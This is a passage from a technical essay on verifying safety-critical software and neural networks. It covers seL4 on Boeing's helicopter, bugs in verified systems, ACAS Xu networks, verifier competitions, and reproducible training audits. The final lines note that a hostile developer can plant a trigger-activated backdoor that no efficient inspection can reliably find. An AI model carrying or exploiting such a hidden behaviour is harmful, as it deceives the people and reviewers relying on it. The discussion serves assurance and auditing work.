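Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding. Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, explains that researchers developed their methods on a small quadcopter, and that Boeing's staff then applied them to the helicopter, to which the researchers had no access. The engineers first moved the whole application, Linux included, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, but it let them split the application into separate parts with a few narrow channels between them. Finally, they rewrote the most important parts to run directly on seL4. In the simplified form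 that seL4's makers describe, the mission computer ended up with these parts:

| Part | Runs as | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | seL4 | Machine-checked proof |
| Ground-station messages, encryption and mission manager | Separate programs on seL4 | Written in Ivory, a language that prevents many kinds of crash, but with no proof that they do the right thing |
| Network access | Separate program on seL4 | Carefully written ordinary C |
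| Camera and Wi-Fi | Linux in a virtual machine | None, and the designers expected security holes |

The design does not rely on the network program being secure. An attacker who controlled it could change or insert messages, but the encryption program would reject any without valid authentication. The camera software can send false data to the mission manager, which checks it before use. Engineers later put a checked monitor around a learned pilot on the X-62A test fighter for a similar reason.

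The testers then attacked the new version. They had all its code and documentation and access to all its external communications. The programme also gave them full control of the camera's virtual machine, as if an earlier attack on it had succeeded. They could not get from that virtual machine into the rest of the system. In February 2017, the helicopter flew a planned route near Mesa, Arizona, while under cyber attack, with a safety pilot on board. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety, and the pilot did not touch the controls.

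The test is good evidence that the isolation worked, because the testers started with far more access than most attackers would have. It does not show how much the kernel proof contributed. Boeing's engineers also divided up the software and rewrote parts of it in a safer language, and an unproved separation kernel might have survived the same attacks. The argument from the kernel's proved isolation to the security of the whole aircraft remained informal. That argument works best for claims about which parts can communicate, such as "only authenticated commands reach the flight computer." No kernel can guarantee that the mission manager chooses a safe route, because that depends on what the mission manager does.

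### What the proof takes for granted

Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware works as its makers describe, so a processor fault or physical tampering can invalidate the conclusions. The proof also does not cover the code that starts the kernel, about 1,200 lines in 2009, or the small amount of assembly code that controls the processor directly. The kernel's code for restricting devices that can write to memory without going through the processor has no proof either. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

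The specification may also be wrong. Klein and colleagues note that a cynic might say their proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They accept that the proof cannot show that the specification matches what users expect, but reply that the specification is shorter than the code and simpler to examine. The integrity and confidentiality proofs partly answer the objection by showing that the specification has properties users want.

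People also have to trust the program that checks the proof, and such programs can have faults. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how the developers of Lean, a proof language that seL4 does not use, added new checkers after AI agents had proved effective at finding faults in the existing one. Isabelle can export its proofs for a small independent checker to examine.

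In July 2026, two assumptions behind the kernel's proof turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists two faults that also affected versions with proofs. Both were in code that the proof assumes to be correct. One could crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors and had been present in every earlier release. The other could expose or change one processor register when the kernel switched between certain programs. Systems built with the component framework from the helicopter project did not give their components the access needed to cause the crash.

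The next release followed an audit of code that the proofs do not cover. The auditors used the list of assumptions to decide where to look. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues.

### Why verified systems still fail

seL4's crash supports a common objection to formal proof, that systems with proofs fail anyway. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, tested this objection on three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several computers and has a machine-checked proof. The researchers read the code, disrupted the network and storage during tests, and checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs.

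| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, disk or operating system | 11 | A server expected each message to arrive in one piece, and crashed when one did not |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the program that should have checked the proof had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
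| Proved protocols | 0 | – |

The specification bug shows how a program can pass verification without doing what users expect. IronFleet's server discarded duplicate requests, as users would want. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn this feature off, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover this feature.

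Verdi had a bug in a recursive routine, generated from proved code, that built a list of missing entries. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the routine ran out of stack memory and crashed the server. The proof covered the routine's result but not the memory it needed. The Power of Ten bans recursion to prevent this kind of failure, so the older limits on memory and time are still useful when a program's results have been proved correct.

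However, the proofs worked where they applied. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs, but found none in the three systems, whereas even mature systems without proofs had many. IronFleet, which had the least unproved code of the three, had no bugs in its connecting code. seL4's record is similar. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* claims that nobody has found a violation of the specification in proved code since 2009, but reports small defects in every kind of unproved code in the kernel. The foundation promotes seL4, so its claim is weaker evidence than an outside study.

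Three prototypes and 16 bugs are also too few to give a reliable failure rate, and a server crash is just as bad for the user when the protocol is correct. The study is more useful for deciding where to focus review. The parts with bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs assumed to be correct. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for those parts that automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed the tests after finding the bugs, so we don't know how well they would detect new ones.

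## Aircraft collision avoidance: the same function as a table and as a neural network

The seL4 proof covers code that people wrote line by line. Researchers have also tried to prove properties of a safety function produced by a training algorithm. The example they most often use is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its decision logic exists both as a large table of numbers and as a set of small neural networks trained to imitate the table. The two do nearly the same job, so a reviewer can compare them to see what difference the form makes.

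### Seven inputs and five advisories

ACAS Xu tracks one intruder at a time and gives its own aircraft new advice every second. The horizontal logic uses seven inputs.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | −180° to 180° |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | −180° to 180° |
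| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation | 0 to 100 seconds |
| Previous advisory | one of the five below |

The output is one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft does not need to do anything. The other four are weak left and weak right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right turns, at 3 degrees per second.

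The table holds a score for each advisory in each of 120 million states, where a state is one combination of the seven inputs (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018, *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). Sensor readings rarely match a stored state exactly, so the system looks up the nearest one and picks the advisory with the highest score.

The scores come from an optimisation method called dynamic programming. The designers write a model that gives, for each state and advisory, the probability of every state that could follow. They also set a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for alerts that disturb the flight. The score Q of advisory *a* in state *s* is

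Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × max Q(*s′*, *a′*),

where R is the immediate penalty (a negative number), the sum runs over the states *s′* that could come next, and the maximum picks the best advisory *a′* in each.

Suppose a collision subtracts 100 points, a turn subtracts 1, and the encounter will end within the next second. If flying straight has a 10% chance of collision, "clear of conflict" scores 0.10 × (−100) = −10. If a turn cuts the chance to 1%, it scores −1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −2, so the system advises the turn. The computer then uses −2 as the value of reaching this state when it scores the options one second earlier, and it works backwards in this way through the whole table.

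### From two gigabytes to three megabytes

The full table takes hundreds of gigabytes. The developers reduced it by a factor of 180, mostly by removing states where neighbouring scores were similar, but the remaining 120 million states have five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take more than 2 gigabytes. Certified aircraft computers do not have that much memory, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues estimated that anything under 120 megabytes would fit.

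They first tried decision trees, which sort states into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions. Trees of up to 100 megabytes gave a different advisory than the table did in more than 6% of states. A single neural network with about 600,000 parameters (weights and biases) needed 2.4 megabytes and differed from the table in 2% of states, but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer.

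Forty-five small networks replaced the large one to reduce computing time. There is one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation, and each has about 11,000 parameters. The aircraft needs to run only one network for any state, so an answer takes slightly less time than a table lookup.

In 10 million simulated encounters, aircraft guided by the table came dangerously close in 1.47 of every 10,000. The first set of small networks trained to compress the table did about 25% worse. After the researchers removed a sharp jump from the training data and adjusted the training target, the rate fell to 1.45. On average, the networks then did marginally better than the table, although they reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often.

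### Checking an entry and checking a weight

Each table entry is a score for one action in one state, such as a strong left turn when an intruder is 5,000 feet ahead at a certain speed and heading. Anyone with the designers' model and the full table can recompute that score from the entries for the states that could follow. Correcting a wrong entry changes the advice only for readings that use that state.

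A person reading one entry per second would need 19 years to read all 600 million entries, but a simple program can scan them and list every state in which an intruder is close ahead and the advice is "clear of conflict". The scan leaves no gaps because the system always uses stored states. It shows what the table will advise, but not whether the designers' model of flight is realistic.

A reviewer who sees a weight of 0.37 cannot tell which encounters depend on it or what its value should be. Julian and colleagues showed this incidentally when they tried to speed up the large network by deleting its smallest weights, 2% at a time, and retraining after each step. The resulting changes in advice were scattered across all kinds of encounter.

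The researchers ran the network on all 120 million stored states and compared its answers with the table. But the network computes a new answer for every reading, including those between the stored states, and it may behave differently there. Ruling that out requires a proof that covers a whole region of inputs at once.

### Bounds and splits

A neural network verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It then either finds an input in the region that breaks the condition or proves that there is none. A small example shows how. Take one input x between 0 and 1, and the output

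y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

As before, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 0.6.

The quick method propagates intervals through the network, much as Astrée does through a C program. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives a range for y from −0.5 (0 − 0.5) to 1 (1 − 0). This range is sound but too wide to prove the requirement, because the method treats the two terms as independent when both depend on the same x.

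Splitting on the second ReLU recovers the lost information:

- If x is at most 0.5, the second ReLU gives zero and y = x, which lies between 0 and 0.5.
- If x is at least 0.5, the second ReLU gives x − 0.5 and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The true range is therefore 0 to 0.5, and the requirement holds. In each case the verifier has to keep the formula as well as the interval. With intervals alone, the second case would still give 0 to 1.

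Each ReLU that needs splitting has two cases, so *n* of them can produce 2^*n* combinations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which could produce 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations. A practical verifier has to avoid checking nearly all of them.

### What Reluplex proved

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented the first verifier that could handle networks of this size. The verifier extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables, and at first allows values that don't match the ReLU function. It corrects these mismatches one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after correcting it five times. Each split also tightens the bounds on other variables. After splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, these bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

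The team wrote ten properties for a prototype set of the 45 networks. The table below lists them in shortened form. Each time is the total for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same encounters: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
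| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, coming from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
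| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | false | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

The two properties were false for different reasons. Property 8 exposed a real fault, an input for which the network contradicted the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 was a bad requirement, a kind of mistake people also make when they write requirements for code. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away, and the developers decided this was acceptable.

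General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, the best of the five solvers answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete. For a problem in this class, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem could be adapted to solve all the others quickly.

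The argument turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the solver has to find true-or-false values that satisfy them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute whether this clause holds:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

If a and b are 0 and c is 1, the inner sum is 0 and y is 0. In the other seven cases the sum is at least 1, so y is 1. A network can contain one such unit per clause and add up their outputs. For a puzzle with *n* clauses, the verifier must determine whether the total can reach *n*, which is possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

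The inputs to a real network can also take values between 0 and 1, so the argument must exclude them. Katz and colleagues added, for each input, the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) with a very small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. This does not work as printed, because both terms are zero at x = 0.5, so that value passes. Requiring max(0, 0.5 − x) + max(0, x − 0.5) to equal 0.5 works, because the sum is the distance of x from 0.5, and only 0 and 1 are exactly 0.5 away.

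Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). In an earlier version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), they point out that the other half lets a computer guess real numbers with no limit on the number of digits. They accepted the conclusion and strengthened it by showing that the problem is just as hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

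The result is less limiting than Rice's theorem, which rules out a general checker for programs. A feedforward ReLU network has no loops, so a verifier with enough time can always answer a question about it. But that may take longer than anyone can wait, and the reviewer cannot predict from the number of weights whether it will.

### Verified advice and unsafe encounters

Each of the ten properties concerns one output from one network. An encounter involves a sequence of outputs, and the aircraft moves between them, so a network can satisfy a property without preventing a collision. Property 3, for example, covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with the aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. They close at a minimum of 1,940 feet per second, so they meet within 0.93 seconds. In that time a strong turn moves the aircraft about 22 feet sideways.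 If the two are at the same altitude, they collide even if the network gives the advice the property requires.

The property also covers just one part in about 40 million of the networks' input range, because it applies only within set limits on distance, angles and speeds.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole encounters instead. This is called closed-loop verification, because each advisory changes the aircraft's position and so affects the next input. They assumed ideal conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory at once. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

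Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all the unsafe situations into about 1.27 million groups, and for each group calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier. They rounded those earlier positions, headings and speeds to a grid, and ran the networks on the rounded values to see which values would have produced the advisory that led to the collision. They repeated this second by second until no earlier situations were left or the aircraft were out of range of each other, where every encounter starts. If the aircraft were out of range, they had a complete path to a collision, which they replayed on the original networks without rounding.

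With this approach, it usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also happened with the original networks. In one collision, a slow aircraft begins to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but cannot get out of the way in time. In another, the intruder is catching up from behind and the aircraft is already moving clear of its path when the network orders a turn that brings the aircraft back into it. In a third, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passes from −180° to 180°. The direction has hardly changed, but the network's input has jumped from one end of its range to the other.

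These cases do not contradict the earlier proofs, since none of the proved properties guaranteed that the aircraft would avoid a collision. They also do not show that compression was the cause, because Bak and Tran did not run the same analysis on the original table. Against a much faster intruder, perhaps no advice given at ten nautical miles would be enough. The tail chase is harder to excuse, since the aircraft would have been safe without the system.

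Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude, and about one per 21 million when the altitude difference was changing. None of the latter involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. Regulators can simulate far more encounters. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* describes simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours for the crewed version of the system. But a simulation of typical traffic mainly measures how often the system fails, and can miss a rare state in which it always fails.

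Bak and Tran did prove one version safe. If the system rounds its inputs before passing them to the network, and the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, no encounter under their assumptions ends in a collision. The proof took 32 minutes. The result has little practical use because those speeds are above an airliner's normal cruise, but the method matters more. Rounding leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so the network behaves like a large lookup table whose entries the computer calculates as needed. A tool can then check a network of any size or design by running it on every possible input. Rounding loses a little accuracy but restores much of what made the table reviewable.

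### Keeping part of the table

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) describes another way to use the table, developed by Airbus and its research partners. Before the system flies, a verifier tries to prove, region by region, that the network's advice agrees with the table's. In flight, the system uses the network in regions where the proof succeeded and a stored piece of the table everywhere else.

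The memory saved depends on how much the verifier can prove. Julian and colleagues had a table of about 2.4 gigabytes and a target of 120 megabytes, or 5% of the table's size. For a hybrid to fit, the verifier would have to prove agreement for at least 95% of the table, and a little more to leave room for the network and the list of proved regions.

Reviewers of such a hybrid would have to trust the verifier and the short piece of ordinary code that chooses between network and table, but they would not have to understand the weights or trust the training. Any mistake in the table would also be in the hybrid, so someone would still have to check whole encounters. A later paper, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), uses ACAS Xu to work out how an applicant could argue for approval under a planned aviation standard for machine learning.

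### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Developers of these tools compare them each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists 13 tools and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

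ACAS Xu has become an easy problem for verification tools. The 2026 competition posed 186 queries based on the ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools settled them all. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47, at least 35 of which concern property 2, the bad requirement. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of what appear to be the 45 queries for property 1, whereas Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on the 41 it could prove.

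The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 queries in the main part of the competition. As in the small example above, it computes bounds first and splits only where the bounds are too loose, but it handles many cases at once on a graphics processor. Its results on four sets of problems show that size does not predict difficulty well.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Queries settled by the winner |
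|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, on queries chosen to be hard | not given | 38 of 60 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, multiply computed values together, so splitting ReLUs is not enough to make them linear. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. Its large lead on this set is uncertain because the set has almost no known counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition.

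The image queries also test a much weaker property than the ACAS Xu queries do. Nobody can define numerically what makes a picture show an aeroplane, so the usual property is local robustness, which means that the network's answer, right or wrong, stays the same when each pixel changes by no more than a small amount.

For language models, the provable regions are tiny. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports checks that the most likely next word from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, stays the same when the numbers representing the text change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the check succeeded on 40% of 50 samples. Even this is weaker than a proof, because the check relies on a safety factor that the researchers raised from 1.5 to 2 after the smaller value let false results through.

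The verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect, including the winner, which gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers produced it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. An aircraft maker that wanted credit for a verifier's proof would have to qualify the verifier, as Airbus did with Caveat. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check, so reviewers would not have to trust the verifier itself. Even a correct proof usually describes a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step, so a property that holds by a very small margin in the proof may fail on the aircraft.

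## Why the coding rules do not make trained weights reviewable

Reviewers of ordinary code mostly rely on reading it, and coding rules keep it readable. If developers apply the same rules to a neural network, the program that runs the network will satisfy nearly all of them, but the weights will be no easier to read. A verifier can still prove particular properties of the network if it is small.

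### The consent routine as a single neuron

The single node that does the job of the consent routine permits the command if ReLU(A + B − F − 1) is positive. In C it could look like this:

```c
bool permit(const float x[3])   /* x holds A, B and F */
{
    static const float w[3] = {1.0f, 1.0f, -1.0f};
    static const float bias = -1.0f;
    float s = bias;
    for (int i = 0; i < 3; i++) {
        s = s + w[i] * x[i];
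    }
    return fmaxf(0.0f, s) > 0.0f;
}
```

The loop always makes three passes, and the routine never calls itself or allocates memory. The sum `s` stays between −2 and 1, so it cannot overflow. A larger feedforward network only needs longer loops and more numbers.

A single test with both consents set and no fault (110) runs every statement. If the bias were −0.5 instead of −1, that test would still pass, but the neuron would be badly wrong.

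| A | B | F | Required | Sum with bias −1 | Sum with bias −0.5 | Result with bias −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | permit | 1 | 1.5 | permit |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse | −1 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse | 0 | 0.5 | permit (wrong) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse | 0 | 0.5 | permit (wrong) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | refuse | 0 | 0.5 | permit (wrong) |

One consent is now enough, and the fault flag has no effect when both consents are set. The four MC/DC tests for the original routine would catch this, since they include all three wrong rows. But a coverage tool requires those tests only because the original code contains the decision `A && B && !F`. The only decisions in the neuron's code are whether to continue the loop and whether the final value is positive. Tests 110 and 000 make each of these evaluate to both true and false, so they give full MC/DC, and the faulty neuron passes both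 tests.

A careful tester would still write the missing tests, because the requirement mentions A, B and F. Coverage is supposed to reveal tests that a tester forgot, but here it can't. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can reach 100% coverage of a whole network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A tester could require every ReLU to be both on and off at some point during testing, but tests 110 and 000 also meet that requirement. Testing every combination of on and off states would be thorough, but even an ACAS Xu network has far too many combinations to test.

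### The other rules

| Rule | Code that runs the network | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| No recursion, and a limit on every loop | Meets it | Contain no loops or calls to restrict |
| No memory allocation after start-up | Meets it | Take up a fixed amount of memory |
| No self-modification | Meets it | Meet it if training stops before delivery |
| Structural coverage | Complete after one or two tests | Not measured |
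| Traceability | Traces only to "run the network" | No weight implements one requirement |
| Single-purpose parts | One routine for each type of layer | One node can serve several purposes |
| No unused parts | Meets it | No reliable way to tell which parts are unused |
| Small changes stay small | Rarely needs changing | Retraining can change any weight |
| Delivered file matches an independent rebuild | Recompile and compare | Possible only if someone can repeat the training exactly |

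Even in one neuron, a requirement cannot be traced to a single weight. Whether the weight of −1 on F implements "refuse if the fault flag is set" depends on the other numbers. If A's weight were 2, the sum for 111 would be 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the neuron would permit the command despite the fault. The bias helps to enforce all three conditions, which is why one wrong bias broke all three.

A reviewer also has no single correct value to check a weight against. With the weights above, any bias greater than −2 and no greater than −1 gives the right answer in all eight cases. Multiplying all four numbers by seven doesn't change any decision. A reviewer can work out which values are acceptable for one neuron by going through the eight cases, but not for thousands of neurons that feed into each other.

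Cofer's *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that no layer, neuron or weight represents a design choice that reviewers could trace to a requirement. This matters for safety because reviewers use traceability to show that software has no unintended function. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a joint report by aircraft makers, suppliers and regulators, warns that they may be unable to do this for a neural network. In ordinary code, reviewers can treat a line with no requirement behind it as suspect, but they can't single out weights this way because no weight has a requirement of its own.

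### One number, two meanings

The nuclear manual requires developers to divide software by function and to keep the lowest-level critical routines single-purpose. Training does not produce such a division. Suppose a network has to report aircraft and birds. Let p be 1 if an aircraft is in view and q be 1 if a bird is, and 0 otherwise. The network can store both in one number,

h = p − q,

and later recover the aircraft as ReLU(h) and the bird as ReLU(−h). With only an aircraft in view, h is 1 and the network reports an aircraft. With only a bird, h is −1 and it reports a bird. With both, h is 0 and it reports neither. A tester who tried the aircraft and the bird separately would find that both reports worked.

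Researchers call this superposition. The network represents more features than it has units, so one unit helps represent several features. Training tends to favour this when features rarely occur together, because sharing units saves space and seldom causes an error. In a large network, many features can overlap across many units, and the conflicts are much harder to find than in this example. Developers can still divide the job between networks, as the ACAS Xu researchers did with their 45 networks, but each network is not itself divided into separate parts.

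Superposition also weakens the rule against unused code. A reviewer could delete the nodes that never switched on during testing. This would remove an unwanted behaviour with its own nodes, but not one that shared nodes with useful behaviour. Small weights are not a reliable sign of unused parts either, as Julian and colleagues found when they deleted the smallest ones from their collision-avoidance network.

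### Why a small correction does not stay small

A programmer can often fix a fault by editing one line, and a reviewer can then work out what the edit affects. Training usually corrects a network by changing each number in proportion to its effect on the error. The faulty neuron, with its bias of −0.5, outputs 0.5 when only B is set, but it should output 0. If we train it on that one example with a step size of 0.5, the algorithm subtracts 0.25 from both B's weight and the bias, because only those two numbers affect the output here.

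| Test | Output before | Output after | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B set | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A set | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both set, no fault | 1.5 | 1 | positive |
| Both set, with a fault | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The correction fixed the example and happened to fix the fault case, which the example did not include, but it left A's case wrong. The reviewer has to test everything again to find this out.

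Developers can limit which weights change. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses LoRA, a common method that freezes a language model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an addition of the size used in the paper has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million frozen ones. A reviewer can see which weights are new, but the model uses them to process every input, so its behaviour can still change on any of them.

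### Tasks that nobody can specify

In the examples so far, the reviewer has known what the network should do, because the consent routine has a one-sentence specification and the ACAS Xu networks had a table to imitate. Other networks are useful because nobody can write the specification. "Report a runway whenever one is in the picture" is clear to a pilot, but a programmer needs a condition on the picture's pixel values. If someone could write that condition, a programmer could implement it in ordinary code without training a network.

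Developers supply labelled examples instead, and each example gives the required answer for only one input. A small greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, or about 10^24,082. Most are meaningless noise, but even a million examples leave out nearly all the realistic pictures. AVSI lists some conditions that can make such a system perform worse, including snow, smoke, a scratched lens and an ageing sensor.

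The lack of a specification also changes what a failed test means. If ordinary code gives a wrong answer, either the code or the requirement has a fault that someone can find and fix. AVSI quotes researchers who argue that a learned component seldom gets everything right, even on its test data, so developers must assume that it will sometimes fail. A reviewer who finds one misclassified image therefore cannot tell whether it is one of the expected errors or a sign of a more serious problem.

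Cofer describes perception as a strength of neural networks but also the hardest use to verify, because of the networks' size and requirements. He considers ACAS Xu easier to verify, and it may be possible to show that its networks do nothing unintended.

### The nuclear manual's rule on readable code

The Department of the Air Force's rule on readable source code extends to code that another program generated. A training program generates a network's weights automatically, and they determine what the system does, much as source code does. If the rule covers weights, a large network fails it, because the reviewing team could read every number and still not understand the network. Applying the rule this way is an inference, not an Air Force ruling, since the department did not write it with neural networks in mind.

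The manual counts data such as weights as software, which weakens the argument that its coding rules don't apply to them. However, its sentence on intelligibility refers only to source code, and a developer might argue that only the short program that runs the weights is source code. That sentence also uses "should", so a network would not necessarily be disqualified for breaking it.

The rule that the software must do what it is authorised to do "and nothing else" is harder to avoid, because it is mandatory and applies to the whole system. The team cannot show that the system meets this rule by reading the short program. For the consent neuron, they could check all eight input combinations or study the four numbers, so the manual does not exclude all weights. It would exclude a network with too many possible inputs to test and numbers nobody can interpret, unless the team had some other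 proof.

### Repeating the training

Some of the rules do apply to trained networks. If the developer stops training before delivery and keeps the weights in read-only memory, the network cannot change in service. The developer can also use configuration control, which means recording exactly what each version contains. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Europe's aviation regulator wants to be able to match a delivered network to a known dataset and training setup.

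Ideally, an outside team would confirm that match itself, as it does for nuclear weapon software by recompiling the source code. For a network, the team would have to repeat the training and compare the two sets of weights. These usually differ even if nobody has cheated, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

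Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that an auditor's result may therefore differ from the original even when the original computation was correct. *Verde* (2025) presents a library called RepOps that makes different processors add in the same order. Two parties who disagree about a training result can then settle the dispute by repeating a short segment of the training.

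In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used RepOps to train a 1.6-billion-parameter language model. They also fixed the order of the training data and made each random number depend only on a starting value and a position in the sequence. Anyone can replay a training step on ordinary hardware, including an Apple laptop, and compare the result with the published record. The run used 400 billion tokens (pieces of text), or roughly 85,000 steps at its main batch size. That is too many for one such machine to replay, so the plan is for many people to check a few steps each.

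Reproducible training took about five times as long as a well-optimised ordinary run on the same machines. Auditors also have to trust RepOps, which belongs to Gensyn, the company that trained the model. The Air Force avoids this kind of dependence with its rule on where the outside team gets its compiler.

Xia and colleagues have a cheaper method for a customer who pays someone else to fine-tune a model, meaning to train it further on the customer's data. The provider first seals a record of every step so that it cannot change the record later. The auditor then picks steps at random and repeats them. If *k* of *N* steps are false and the auditor picks *s*, the chance of picking at least one false step is

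1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*),

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* steps from *n*. With 200 steps and 10 checks, the chance is 5% for one false step and 41% for ten. It is somewhat higher in practice, because the auditor also replays the steps leading up to each chosen one. In a trial on a model with 7 billion parameters, a random audit caught a step whose record claimed that the weights had not changed when they had. Checking unusual-looking steps more often halved the audit time or better for some kinds of cheating, but made it 38% longer for another.

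These methods prove where the weights came from. An exact rebuild is useful for ordinary software because the team has already read the source code and knows what it does. Replaying a training run shows that the recorded data and procedure produced the weights, but the team cannot tell from either record how the network behaves. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that replay rules out undisclosed training data but does not remove a model's biases. Xia and colleagues' guarantee does not cover harmful data that the provider declared in the records.

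### What inspection can miss

A hostile developer can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. In theory, no efficient inspection method can find every backdoor.

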